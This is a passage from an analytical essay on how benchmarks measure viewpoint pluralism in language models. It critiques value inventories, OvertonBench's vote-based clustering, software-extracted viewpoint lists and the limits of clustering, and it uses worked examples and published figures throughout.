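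If a model's answers do not follow the structure found in human answers, a foundation score is still a correct average of six answers, but it no longer supports predictions about other answers in the same category. The score can also mislead, because agreement raises it on all 36 statements in the newer questionnaire. A model that agrees with every statement by answering 4 scores 4 on all six foundations, and that even profile could look conservative.

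The structure also depends on what counts as a respondent. Factor analysis requires variation, which in psychology comes from differences between people. With language models, it could come from different models, different assigned characters or repeated runs of one model, and each source might produce a different set of categories.

A profile with a clean structure may still not describe what users see. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models' Schwartz and personality scores with how likely the models were to give particular replies to real users' questions. Human raters had previously linked these replies to values and personality traits. The questionnaire profiles did not reliably match the profiles based on replies. A test of pluralism in ordinary conversations therefore needs to examine conversations, whichever list of values it uses.

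### An inventory written by GPT-4

Some researchers use a different list for every situation. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) started with 31,000 situations that people had typed into a demonstration of an earlier moral-judgement model. GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties relevant to each situation. The list for telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, for example, includes honesty and the friend's well-being. GPT-4 also explained each item and labelled it as supporting the action, opposing it or depending on the context. The dataset has 218,000 items, about seven per situation. Counting each wording once leaves about 4,200 values, 4,600 rights and 12,800 duties.

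Crowdworkers checked a tenth of the data, and all three raters approved 91 per cent of those items. When the researchers asked them to add anything missing, they did so 0.35 per cent of the time. Another 613 people, recruited to include marginalised groups, showed no significant differences between groups in their judgements, but all lived in the United States. The researchers also found matches in the dataset for 97.5 per cent of the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

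These checks are better evidence of accuracy than of completeness. Someone who has just read seven plausible items may struggle to think of an eighth, and a right can appear somewhere in the dataset yet be missing from a situation where it matters. The same team later trained smaller models, called Kaleido, on GPT-4's output and set one version to produce about 11 items per situation. Judges preferred that version's coverage to GPT-4's in 86 per cent of comparisons, which suggests that GPT-4's lists did leave things out, although the judges may simply have liked longer lists.

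Repetition is a separate problem. Kaleido removes items with similar wording, but some overlapping items remain. Sorensen and colleagues show eight items from one version of Kaleido for driving at the maximum speed allowed on a road. Three concern obeying the law (rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and a duty to follow traffic laws), and three concern safety (safety itself, a right to safety, and a right to life and physical integrity). The other two are efficiency and freedom of movement. An answer that discussed only law and safety could cover six of the eight items and score 0.75, while one that discussed only efficiency and freedom of movement would score 0.25. Merging the overlapping items leaves four considerations, and both answers then score 0.50.

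### Scoring answers against the inventory

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) uses the GPT-4 lists to calculate coverage. Its six smaller models, trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media, comment on a situation, and the main model combines their comments into an answer. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another, then compares the answer's sentences with GPT-4's explanation of each item:

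score = (1/|V|) Σ_v max_i 1[s_i entails e_v].

V is the list for the situation, |V| its length, s_i the answer's i-th sentence and e_v the explanation of item v. The expression in brackets is 1 if the inference model assigns the highest probability to entailment and 0 otherwise, so one sentence classified as entailment is enough to cover an item. The test averages the result over 3,132 situations. All items on a list have equal weight, which makes the score sensitive to clones.

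Modular Pluralism raised coverage by an average of 68.5 per cent relative to the baseline. The same method scored highest with a different inference model, but the scores changed. ChatGPT with Modular Pluralism covered 29 per cent of the items when measured with the first inference model and 55 per cent with the second. Some perspectives that seem to be missing may therefore be matches that the first model failed to detect.

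Five people compared 100 pairs of answers without using the inventory. They chose Modular Pluralism's answer as the more pluralistic one more often than they chose the answer from any of three alternatives. This makes it unlikely that the gains come only from GPT-4's lists.

The size of the gains is less clear. An incomplete list can understate them by leaving out relevant points that GPT-4 missed. In one example, a small model warned that taking down the web forum 4chan could drive its users to more hidden places, which the paper presents as a novel perspective. That point counts only if it supports an item already on the list. Repetition can also raise or lower the score, as in the driving example. A higher score does show that answers mention more of the considerations GPT-4 listed, but this is narrower than covering the full range of reasonable views.

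The advantage also depends on which situations are tested. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for VITAL, the health benchmark that takes some of its items from Value Kaleidoscope. The table shows these beside the original results for four models that appear in both studies.

| Main model | General situations: alone | With Modular Pluralism | Health situations: alone | With Modular Pluralism |
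|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17% | 15% | 21% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B | 17% | 29% | 19% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21% | 39% | 19% | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 27% | 38% | 39% | 22% |

For Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B, the method that scores higher on general situations scores lower on health. In the health test, Modular Pluralism scored below the main model alone for six of the seven models. Both studies used the same inference model as the judge, so a change of judge cannot explain the reversal. But the situations and their lists changed together, and the set-ups may differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the reversal comes from the categories.

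### The argument for a wider taxonomy

Zheng and colleagues argue that using a single framework, particularly a Western one, erases distinctions needed for pluralistic answers. Their taxonomy has 31 entries: Schwartz's ten values, six cultural dimensions such as individualism, seven moral theories, four concepts from AI safety, and face, karma, honour and spirituality. The moral theories include Confucianism and Ubuntu, an African ethic of interdependence. For each situation, an inference model selects the six most relevant entries. The system then adjusts a language model's internal activity so that it writes a comment from each perspective, and a main model combines the comments.

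For all seven main models, the resulting answers covered more of VITAL's listed values than the model's own answers did, but the wider list explains little of this improvement. In a comparison across six main models, average coverage was 36.7 per cent with six entries chosen from the 31, 36.3 per cent with all ten of Schwartz's values, and 34.7 per cent with six random entries. The comparison slightly favours the wider list, because six entries chosen from it matched the coverage of Schwartz's ten. The choice of entries mattered more on VITAL's distributional questions, where the system came closer to human answers than the fixed ten did for five of the six models and tied for the sixth.

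Adding a value to the taxonomy does not ensure that the system uses it. In the Overton test, harmfulness was among the six chosen entries for 66 per cent of situations, compared with 22 per cent for Confucianism, 15 per cent for karma, and under 1 per cent for face and Ubuntu. The other four may rarely be relevant to VITAL's health scenarios, or the inference model may fail to detect when they are.

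The 31 entries shape the system's answers, but VITAL scores those answers against its own lists. For a scenario about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from cancer, the system chose benevolence, harmfulness, justice, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and achievement, while VITAL listed protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and rule of law. An answer that explained a Confucian or Ubuntu perspective would gain credit only where it supported one of those four. The test therefore cannot show whether the wider taxonomy brings in the perspectives that Zheng and colleagues wanted to add.

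### The case for lists based on theory

A short list from psychology is easier to interpret and criticize than thousands of machine-written items. Each category has a published definition, so readers know what a high authority score should mean and can dispute it. Critics could see that the five foundations neglected equality, and psychologists revised the list in response. A similar gap is much harder to find among 218,000 items.

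The categories also stay the same across questions, which lets researchers combine results and compare them with human data. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), for instance, can draw on 1,282 Norwegians' answers to the same questionnaire. Value Kaleidoscope's items vary with the situation, so a researcher would have to sort them into broader categories before making a comparable profile.

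Old and new results can remain comparable after a theory is revised. In *Rethinking vegetarianism*, the US participants answered a 57-item Schwartz questionnaire and the Polish participants a 21-item one, but the researchers scored both on the original ten values. Anyone with the answers to individual items can merge nineteen values into ten in this way, but cannot split published averages for ten values into nineteen.

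Some broad patterns also hold when the list changes. Among the Norwegians, care and fairness (the individualizing concerns) correlated at 0.61, and loyalty, authority and purity (the binding concerns) correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two groups were only 0.08 to 0.37. Zakharin and Bates found the same two groups above their seven foundations. In people, the contrast between the groups therefore depends less on the choice of list than the number of foundations does. The main exception is proportionality, because moving it from one group to the other can change the result, as in the invented profile above. Researchers whose conclusions depend on the contrast can calculate it with proportionality in each group.

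## Viewpoints drawn from people's votes on each other's statements

OvertonBench groups its participants by how they vote on one another's statements and treats each group as a viewpoint. Psychologists and GPT-4, by contrast, wrote their lists of values before anyone judged a model's answers against them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues publish results for each of OvertonBench's 15 political questions in enough detail to calculate how much the grouping affects the scores.

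### From votes to viewpoints

The participants were 1,208 English-speaking people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The political questions come from Model Slant. The other 45 come from PRISM, a collection of questions from people around the world, and include "Is piracy theft?" and "Are there aliens?". Each participant answered three questions, so each question had about 60 participants.

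For each question, participants first wrote a short statement of their own view. They then read answers from eight models and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each answer represented their perspective. Finally, they voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other people.

The grouping method adapts the one used by Polis, an online platform for public consultations. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) report in *Polis* that local and national decision-making bodies have used the platform and that the results have directly affected legislation. The method turns each vote into 1, −1 or 0, so people who vote alike lie close together. An algorithm called k-means then places several centres among them, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps. The Computational Democracy Project,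 which runs Polis, calls k-means old, simple and very limited in the patterns it can find, but values it because it is predictable and easy to interpret.

The OvertonBench version also creates a new group when someone is too far from the centre of every existing group, and merges groups that are very similar. It compares two people only on statements they have both voted on, and there may be few of these. If two people each vote on ten statements drawn at random from 60, they will have fewer than two in common on average. The real overlap may be larger, because participants could cast more than ten votes and the first participants had only a small starting set to vote on.

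Four settings control the result: a ceiling of 10 or 20 groups, two thresholds for distances and outliers, and a minimum group size of one, three or five people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried all 54 combinations with five random starting points each, which makes 270 runs per question. They kept the run with the highest silhouette score, a measure of how clearly the groups separate. For each person,

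s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other members of the person's group and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Someone at a distance of 0.4 from their own group and 0.8 from the next one scores 0.5. A score near zero means that either group would suit the person about equally well, and a negative score means that the other group would fit better. The chosen groupings averaged 0.38 over the 60 questions, which the researchers describe as moderate separation with some overlap.

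A grouping can have a high silhouette score even when its groups are small. Suppose a person is, on average, at a distance of 1.2 from the rest of their group and 1.0 from the nearest other group. They score −0.17. Giving them a group of their own raises their score to zero, which is the usual convention for someone alone in a group, and it usually raises the scores of the people they leave behind too.

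### Viewpoints with a single holder

The 15 political questions have between 3 and 19 viewpoints each, or 144 in all. Many of the group sizes can be worked out from the published scores, because weighted coverage is the share of participants who belong to the groups that an answer covers. On gay conversion, 61 participants formed 13 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of these, with 50 members between them, so the other 11 people must have formed 11 groups of one. On firing government workers, at least 12 of the 19 viewpoints were held by one person each. Across all the political questions, at least 42 viewpoints, or 29 per cent of the total, had only one member. Very small groups are therefore common on these questions, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe them as rare.

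On gay conversion, the one-person viewpoints determine the whole ranking by unweighted coverage. All eight models covered every viewpoint that had more than one holder, so every model would have scored 1 if the researchers had left out the one-person viewpoints. Claude scores 2/13 (0.154) and o4-mini scores 5/13 (0.385), a difference of three viewpoints with one holder each.

A small change of this kind seems to have happened on another question. One version of the paper reports 1,209 participants and lists four viewpoints on climate policy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' poster reports 1,208 participants and lists three viewpoints on regulating carbon emissions, held by 49, 3 and 8 people. These figures are consistent with the fourth viewpoint having belonged to one person whom the researchers later removed from the data. On the shorter list, o4-mini's score rises from 0.25 to 0.33, but its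 weighted score barely changes, from 0.80 to 0.82.

Polis itself would have produced much shorter lists of viewpoints. It can report no more than five groups, whereas 12 of OvertonBench's 15 political questions have more than five. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Polis reported only two groups in about three quarters of the conversations for which the number is known.

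Even within those limits, the number of groups depends on technical details. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive and starts each calculation from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. Gelauff does not consider either number more correct, but advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting has closed.

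### Counting viewpoints or counting people

Two answers can have the same coverage while representing very different numbers of participants.

| Question | Model | Coverage | Weighted coverage | People in covered groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia as an ally | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.500 | 0.068 | 4 of 59 |
| Russia as an ally | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.500 | 0.864 | 51 of 59 |
| Mass deportations | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.364 | 0.067 | 4 of 60 |
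| Mass deportations | GPT-4.1 | 0.364 | 0.767 | 46 of 60 |
| Gay conversion | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.154 | 0.820 | 50 of 61 |
| Gay conversion | o4-mini | 0.385 | 0.869 | 53 of 61 |

Claude covered half of the viewpoints on Russia, but only one person held each of the four it covered. On gay conversion, it covered few viewpoints, but most of the people held one of them. On gun control, o4-mini's answer scored 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. The other seven models covered none of the six gun control viewpoints, so weighting could not change their scores.

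Weighting affects the ranking less across all 60 questions than these examples might suggest. The table shows the plain average and the adjusted scores that Poole-Dayan and colleagues use for their main results.

| Model | Coverage, plain average | Coverage, adjusted | Weighted coverage, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.389 | 0.404 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.407 | 0.397 | 0.519 |
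| GPT-4.1 | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.389 | 0.387 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.381 | 0.384 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.429 |

DeepSeek V3 ranks first and Gemma 3 last on every measure. DeepSeek R1 ranks second on adjusted coverage but seventh on weighted coverage. The order of the other models hardly changes, except that Claude and Llama 4 swap places.

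Few of these differences are statistically significant. The researchers tested each model against the average of all eight. On unweighted coverage, only Gemma differed significantly (p = 0.016). On weighted coverage, V3 was significantly above average (p = 0.035) and Gemma significantly below it (p = 0.036). R1 did not differ significantly from the average on either score, so its fall of five places may be mostly noise. None of the three significant results would remain so after a Bonferroni correction for the eight tests on each score.

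The choice of questions has a clearer effect. On the political questions, o4-mini has the highest weighted coverage (0.540, p = 0.0001) and Claude the lowest (0.177, p = 0.0004). On the PRISM questions, V3 has the highest (0.617) and o4-mini the lowest (0.468). Both differ significantly from the average, although o4-mini's difference is borderline (p = 0.042).

The way the researchers combined the questions also contributed to R1's second place. R1 ties for fourth on plain averages but ranks second on the adjusted scores, which come from a regression that allows for some questions being harder than others. Every model answered every question, so a regression that weighted the questions equally would preserve the gaps between the plain averages. The gaps change, which implies that the regression gave some questions more weight than others.

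The political questions suggest why, because each model's adjusted score on them is 0.017 less than the share of all 144 viewpoints that the model covers. The regression therefore appears to count each viewpoint once, which gives the question with 19 viewpoints more than six times the weight of the question with three. This weighting changes which model comes last on the political questions, from Claude (0.207) by the plain average to V3 (0.219) after adjustment. The number of viewpoints listed for a question can thus affect a ranking through both the question's score and its weight in the overall average.

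### Do longer lists lower the scores?

All eight models score higher on the PRISM questions than on the political ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues attribute this to the PRISM questions' shorter lists, which average 7.1 viewpoints, compared with 9.6 for the political questions. If models covered the same number of viewpoints on both sets, the longer lists would lower the average score from about 0.43 to 0.32. The actual average on the political questions is 0.28, so list length could account for most of the gap.

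Comparing individual questions gives much weaker support. The researchers report an average correlation of −0.17 between the number of viewpoints and coverage, ranging from −0.05 for R1 to −0.29 for V3. At −0.17, list length accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in scores. Within the 15 political questions, the published figures give a correlation of about +0.26 between the number of viewpoints and the models' average coverage. This could easily be due to chance with so few questions, but it does not fit the explanation based on list length. For example, the models averaged 0.46 on defunding the police, which had 17 viewpoints, and 0.17 on trans rights, which had three.

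One reason may be that small groups reach the threshold more easily when opinions of an answer are mixed. Suppose half the members of a group of 50 rate an answer 5 and the other half rate it 2. The average is 3.5, so the group doesn't count as covered. If each member became a separate viewpoint, half of the 50 would be covered, and the score for these people would rise from 0 to 0.5. Splitting groups therefore adds viewpoints to the list, but it can also add covered ones. The PRISM questions may also be easier, because answers about friendship or raising children can satisfy most people more readily than answers about deportation.

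### Coverage and neutrality

Because the political questions and many of the models' answers come from Model Slant, Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare coverage with perceived political neutrality. They report a correlation of −0.41, so models with higher coverage tended to look less neutral, and they see a possible trade-off between neutrality and pluralism. For example, o4-mini has the highest coverage on these questions, but Model Slant's participants ranked it the second most slanted model.

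The correlation is based on only seven models because the comparison omits DeepSeek V3. With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to +0.50, so the data are also compatible with no correlation or a moderate positive one.

The carbon emissions example better shows how the two scores can diverge. o4-mini's answer argued for strict rules and represented the group of 49 but neither of the other two groups. Llama 4's answer recommended balancing emissions cuts with economic growth and represented only the three people who wanted that balance. Both score 0.33 on coverage, but o4-mini scores 0.82 on weighted coverage and Llama 4 scores 0.05. Someone checking for a Democratic or Republican slant might well prefer Llama 4's answer, because a compromise that favours neither camp can look neutral even if few people in either camp feel that it represents them.

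A later comparison supports the same conclusion, but it relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions of how participants would rate newer models' answers to the political questions. Gemini 3 Pro came last of 11 models, with an adjusted coverage of 0.188, although Model Slant had found Google's models the most neutral. The predictions can be quite inaccurate for individual models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's adjusted coverage was 0.329 with predicted ratings and 0.226 with human ratings.

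### Testing other thresholds and other groupings

To check whether their rankings depend on requiring an average rating of 4, Poole-Dayan and colleagues lowered the threshold in steps to 3.6 and compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's τ. This is the number of pairs of models in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. For unweighted coverage, the median τ was 0.64, equivalent to 23 of the eight models' 28 pairs staying in the same order and five reversing. The top three models stayed the same throughout, so the top of the ranking is more stable than the middle, where the scores are very close.

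The paper does not check the groupings in a similar way. For each question, it chooses the settings that give the highest silhouette score, then calculates all the model scores from that one grouping. The public leaderboard lets visitors change the question set and the scoring, but its description still defines coverage by the study's opinion clusters. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to present a wider range of views and evaluates them on OvertonBench, replacing the human ratings with a judge model's predictions but keeping the official clusters. A gain on that test could therefore depend on the same one-person viewpoints as the original scores.

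The study's pilot is the closest thing to a test with different categories. Its participants chose one of three preset stances (liberal, conservative or neutral). o4-mini scored highest in the pilot and also on the political questions in the full study, where people's votes produced an average of 9.6 viewpoints. Gemma 3 underperformed in the pilot but came fourth on those questions. This suggests that o4-mini's lead may hold across very different lists of viewpoints, while Gemma 3's position may not. The evidence is indirect because the participants differed and the full study kept only half of the pilot's questions.

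Poole-Dayan and colleagues have made the data and code public, so anyone could do a proper check without new participants by scoring the same ratings under each of the 54 settings and counting how often the models' ranking changes. Two extreme groupings would also be useful for comparison. If each participant is a separate viewpoint, coverage and weighted coverage both equal the share of participants who rated the answer 4 or higher. If all participants form one group, an answer scores 1 or 0, depending on its average rating across all participants.

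### What participants' votes can and cannot settle

Poole-Dayan and colleagues prefer votes to labels from researchers or software because participants themselves show whose views they share. The groups reflect how people understand one another's statements, without the biases of a language model that sorts text. The team first tried a natural language inference model, as Modular Pluralism did, but found that it failed on long answers and on sentences with several claims. The study's ratings have a similar advantage, because the people who hold a view decide whether an answer represents it.

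The votes also give some evidence that the groups are meaningful. In groups of more than one person, members approved of 85 per cent of the statements by other members that they judged. Across all groups, people approved of 49 per cent of statements from outside their group and disapproved of 38 per cent. The test is partly circular, because the researchers formed the groups from the same votes. It also cannot show that a question has nine viewpoints rather than four, since a coarser grouping might separate people just as well. The 49 per cent approval rate for outsiders' statements suggests that some of the listed viewpoints overlap considerably.

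Poole-Dayan was aware of this problem when designing the method. In a personal account at the end of the paper, she explains that the groups had to be fine enough to capture real minority views, but not so fine that majority views would split and dominate the score. The silhouette score does not ensure either condition, and there is no agreed method that does. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) writes that almost no research has examined which algorithms platforms like Polis should use. He expects more than one defensible answer to what counts as including everyone.

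Leaving out the one-person viewpoints would also have drawbacks. Wu and Bodhwani point out that checking for rare positions can reveal omissions that don't show up in an overall score. But a sample of 60 is too small to estimate precisely how rare a position is. If one person in 60 holds a view, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its share of the population runs from about 0.04 to 9 per cent. A view held by 0.04 per cent of Americans may fall outside any reasonable Overton window, whereas 9 per cent is about one American in eleven. A much larger sample for each question would help to separate the two cases, but the researcher would still have to decide how common a view must be to count.

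Some of the material that defined the groups did not come from the participants. To give the first people something to vote on, the researchers started each political question with ten statements from the pilot. They had no such statements for the PRISM questions, so they used a GPT model to write eight for each, in the style of replies from randomly chosen pilot participants. Later participants saw more statements by other people, but the model's statements helped define the early disagreements on the PRISM questions, which made up three quarters of the total.

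Opening statements can affect how clearly people divide. In the Polis conversations that Gelauff studied, participants disagreed in 29 per cent of votes on the organisers' opening statements and 17 per cent of votes on participants' statements. OvertonBench's participants voted after reading eight AI answers to the same question, which may have influenced some of their votes.

All the participants lived in the United States, including those who judged the questions PRISM had collected around the world. People in India or Sweden might form different groups over whether adult children should look after their parents, and might feel represented by different answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that their scores describe a particular population at a particular time, and hope to extend the study to other countries and languages. Wu and Bodhwani suggest defining a separate set of viewpoints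 for each population, so that it is always clear whose range of opinion a coverage score measures.

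## Viewpoints extracted from text by software

Building a list of viewpoints from votes is slow. OvertonBench, by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, needed more than a thousand participants for 60 questions. People have already written far more opinions in forum threads, reviews and letters to government, and several teams have used software to turn such texts into material for pluralism tests.

### From comments to categories

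Researchers usually collect human text, split it into small units such as claims, group those with nearly the same meaning, and check which groups a model's answer expresses. Their choices at each step affect how broad the categories are.

Suppose a resident writes, "Close the centre at weekends, because the shops would gain and the air would be cleaner." Software that works with whole sentences counts this as one unit, while software that extracts claims counts three, about the closure, trade and air quality. An answer that only proposes a weekend closure might match the whole sentence, but it matches only one of the three claims.

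To group the units, the researcher must set a number of groups, a similarity threshold or a minimum group size. A loose threshold might group "the air would be cleaner" with "fewer children would get asthma", while a strict one would separate them. A minimum group size removes views that few people expressed.

The software may then summarise each group, and a second program judges whether the model's answer expresses the summary. A broad summary such as "residents worry about health" is easier to match than a specific one such as "residents fear that exhaust fumes harm children". If the second program accepts loose matches, one statement can count for several related views, which has much the same effect as using a shorter list.

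Wu and Bodhwani point out that a coverage score can count only the views that appear in the material a team collects. If nobody posted a view in the chosen forum, leaving it out does not lower a model's score.

### Four systems from 2026

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called PluralEval and a dataset called WildSCOPE, which contains about 1,200 threads from three Reddit communities, on economics, politics and personal conduct. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) uses reviews of 100 books from the website Goodreads.

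*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) takes its viewpoints from Kialo, a website where users arrange arguments for and against a claim. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) gathers 42.3 million public comments on proposed US federal regulations and builds a test from 558 of the proposals.

| System | Unit | Grouping | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PluralEval | Single claims from Reddit comments | Software clusters the claims in each thread | Coverage falls when the user's belief is revealed |
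| Latent perspectives | Sentences, then whole reviews | Two layers of clustering | Models under-represent rare perspectives |
| PERSPECTRA | 762 opinions, 373 for and 389 against | Kialo's users and moderators | Models often count too many opinions |
| DOCKET | Claims, argument frames and writing styles | A language model judges pairs as matching or not | Models match people's style better than their claims |

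Unlike the other three, PERSPECTRA tests whether models can tell opinions apart, rather than measuring the coverage of their own answers. GPT-4o rewrote each Kialo opinion in five ways, using Reddit comments as a guide to style. Models then had to count the opinions in a paragraph, match a rewritten argument to its source, or identify the side a paragraph supported.

PluralEval's main comparison keeps the list of viewpoints fixed. The model answers with and without being told what the user believes, so a fall in coverage must come from its answers. But the list can still affect whether coverage rises or falls. Suppose a thread has three supporting and three opposing claims. Without being told the user's belief, a model covers one supporting claim and all three opposing ones, or 4/6. When told that the user supports the proposal, it covers two supporting claims and one opposing claim, or 3/6.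 If the three opposing claims are merged into one, coverage rises from 2/4 to 3/4 for the same answers.

Mundada and colleagues also test whether models can identify which opinions are popular. They add up the Reddit votes for all the claims in each group, so the grouping affects which answer counts as correct. A view with 300 votes ranks above one with 200, but if the software splits the first view into groups with 160 and 140 votes, both rank below the second. In one version of the test, GPT-4.1 identified the more popular of two groups 77.4 per cent of the time, and 71.2 per cent when the prompt included a user's belief.

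### The same texts at different levels of detail

DOCKET shows that the overlap between AI and human comments depends heavily on the unit compared. Depending on the model, 18 to 30 per cent of the claims in a model's comments matched a claim by a human commenter. For argument frames, such as "appeal to statutory intent", and markers of style, such as citing market trends, the figure was 65 to 82 per cent. The unit also affects how models rank. Of the five models tested without extra instructions, GPT-5 had the lowest share of matching claims (18.1 per cent) but the highest share of matching frames (81.9 per cent). Different language models judged the claims and the frames, which may explain part of the contrast.

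Spangher and colleagues also report that 55 to 63 per cent of the models' claims were on the same topic as a human claim but made a different point, and that only 8 to 17 per cent were on a topic no commenter had raised. If the test had required only a shared topic, 83 to 92 per cent of the models' claims would have matched.

Broad categories also give higher scores to answers that touch on every topic. The models commented on 78 to 99 per cent of the provisions in a proposal, compared with 46 per cent for people. Most of the models therefore covered nearly all the provisions that people had discussed, even though they often raised different objections.

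Another choice is how to treat duplicates, since advocacy groups often send agencies thousands of copies of the same letter. Spangher and colleagues group comments with nearly identical wording and extract claims from one representative comment per group. This stops a campaign from filling the list with repeated claims, but it also removes the evidence of how many people signed the letter.

In the study of book reviews, the ranking of the models reverses completely between two levels of grouping. Majer and colleagues first clustered the sentences from 1,000 human reviews of each book. They then sorted the reviews into five "perspectives" based on how many of each review's sentences fell into each cluster. The table shows coverage when the models wrote as a range of assigned characters.

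| Model | Sentence groups covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 75.6% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.5% | 50.4% |

A separate set of human reviews covered 97.6 per cent of the perspectives. The reversal may occur because Gemini writes all-round reviews. Together they mention nearly everything, but each has a similar mix of subjects, so most fall into the same perspective. The second layer is therefore not just a coarser version of the first.

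The perspective scores vary widely between books, with standard deviations of 13 to 20 points, and the middle three models are fairly close. The reversal is also incomplete with the ordinary prompt, because OLMo 2 1B leads at both levels. Still, a reader comparing the models for breadth would choose Gemini based on the first column alone but rank it last based on the second.

### How the teams checked their categories

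A peer reviewer of PluralEval worried that its groups might overlap, for instance if one concerned what is morally right and another what is socially acceptable. Mundada and colleagues replied that annotators preferred PluralEval's grouping to that of another method based on language models in 65.5 per cent of comparisons. This supports their choice of method but does not show how the models' scores would change under the other grouping.

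Mundada and colleagues also had two people check 100 of the judge's decisions about whether an answer expressed a view. The judge agreed with them 80 per cent of the time and was usually too lenient when it did not. The researchers argue that this does not affect comparisons between models, because the leniency applies to all of them. That does not follow, because models that write many loosely related points may gain more from a lenient judge than models that write a few precise ones.

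For the book reviews, GPT-4.1 had to find the odd one out among five sentences, four of them from the same group. It succeeded in 72.4 to 94.6 per cent of cases, depending on how similar the sentences were, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The test covers only the sentence groups. Majer and colleagues report no figure for human agreement and no results for any number of perspectives other than five. They tried keeping more dimensions of the sentence data before clustering and found comparable or worse results. Their review of errors found a group that mixed praise for a book with doubt about its reputation, which shows that sentences on the same topic don't always express the same view.

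Human annotators gave 100 of PERSPECTRA's rewritten arguments an average of 4.92 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original opinion. Nie and colleagues report no check of how Kialo divides the opinions and no results for another division. They rely on Kialo because its moderated debates provide boundaries they did not draw themselves.

In their tests, people matched a rewritten argument to the right opinion 90.6 per cent of the time when they could see the list of opinions. When people had to count the distinct opinions in a paragraph, they agreed with Kialo only 44.0 per cent of the time. The counting task is also harder because the paragraphs are long and mix the arguments together, but the gap suggests that people can use a list reliably even if they would not have drawn it up themselves.

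The models made similar mistakes. On the paragraphs that all 12 models got wrong, 71.5 per cent of their answers were too high. Nie and colleagues interpret this as the models failing to recognise the same opinion in different words. However, some of Kialo's distinctions between opinions are narrow. It lists "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" separately from "Trophy hunting benefits local communities", and an argument about spending hunting fees on both could reasonably count as one opinion or two.

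DOCKET has the most human checks. In a blind test of 52 pairs of claims, people agreed with the judge 87 per cent of the time, or 0.80 on an index that corrects for chance agreement. Annotators also checked 50 labels from each of 11 steps and found 95 per cent of them correct. The software recovered 88 per cent of the links between comments and official responses that an earlier researcher had identified in a dispute over internet regulation. These figures measure whether individual labels and links are right, not how the scores would change if the claims were broader or narrower.

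Even so, software has advantages over a fixed questionnaire. The DOCKET test contains 43,371 distinct claims, about 78 per proposal, and few teams could compile that many by hand. Regrouping stored texts also takes only computing time, whereas changing a survey's answer options means asking people again.

### Kleinberg's theorem

No grouping method can have every property a researcher might want. *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, proves that no rule for partitioning points based on the distances between them can satisfy three conditions at once. The theorem covers distances in general, but it can be explained with points on a line, such as the number of hours per week that residents want the city centre closed to cars.

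Scale invariance means that changing the unit does not change the groups. If a method groups a resident who wants 1 hour with one who wants 2, and separates them from one who wants 10, it must form the same groups when those times are written as 60, 120 and 600 minutes. A rule that joins neighbours less than five units apart fails this condition, because it joins 1 and 2 hours but not 60 and 120 minutes.

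A clustering method has richness if it can produce every possible partition, given the right distances. There are five ways to partition three residents: all together, all separate, or one of three splits into a pair and a single person. A method that always makes two groups can produce only the three splits.

Consistency means that the groups stay the same if members of each group move closer together and different groups move further apart. A rule breaks consistency if it joins residents with neighbouring answers whenever the gap between them is less than a quarter of the distance between the lowest and highest answers. With answers of 0, 3 and 10 hours, the limit is 2.5 hours and everyone stays separate. If the third resident now wants 100 hours, the limit rises to 25 and the first two residents join, although neither has changed their answer.

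Three residents, A, B and C, are enough to sketch the proof. Richness requires that the method group A and B together and keep C apart for some distances, and keep all three apart for others. Place A and B close together and C extremely far away. If we enlarge all the distances enough, each becomes greater than in the case where the method kept all three apart, so consistency requires it to keep them apart here too. If we instead shrink the distances just enough that A and B are closer than in the case where the method grouped them, C is still further away than it was in that case, so consistency requires the method to group A and B. But scale invariance requires the same answer both times, because enlarging and shrinking only change the unit.

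Every automatic method therefore lacks at least one desirable property. Methods that set the number of perspectives at five or require a minimum group size lack richness, and those that use a fixed similarity threshold lack scale invariance.

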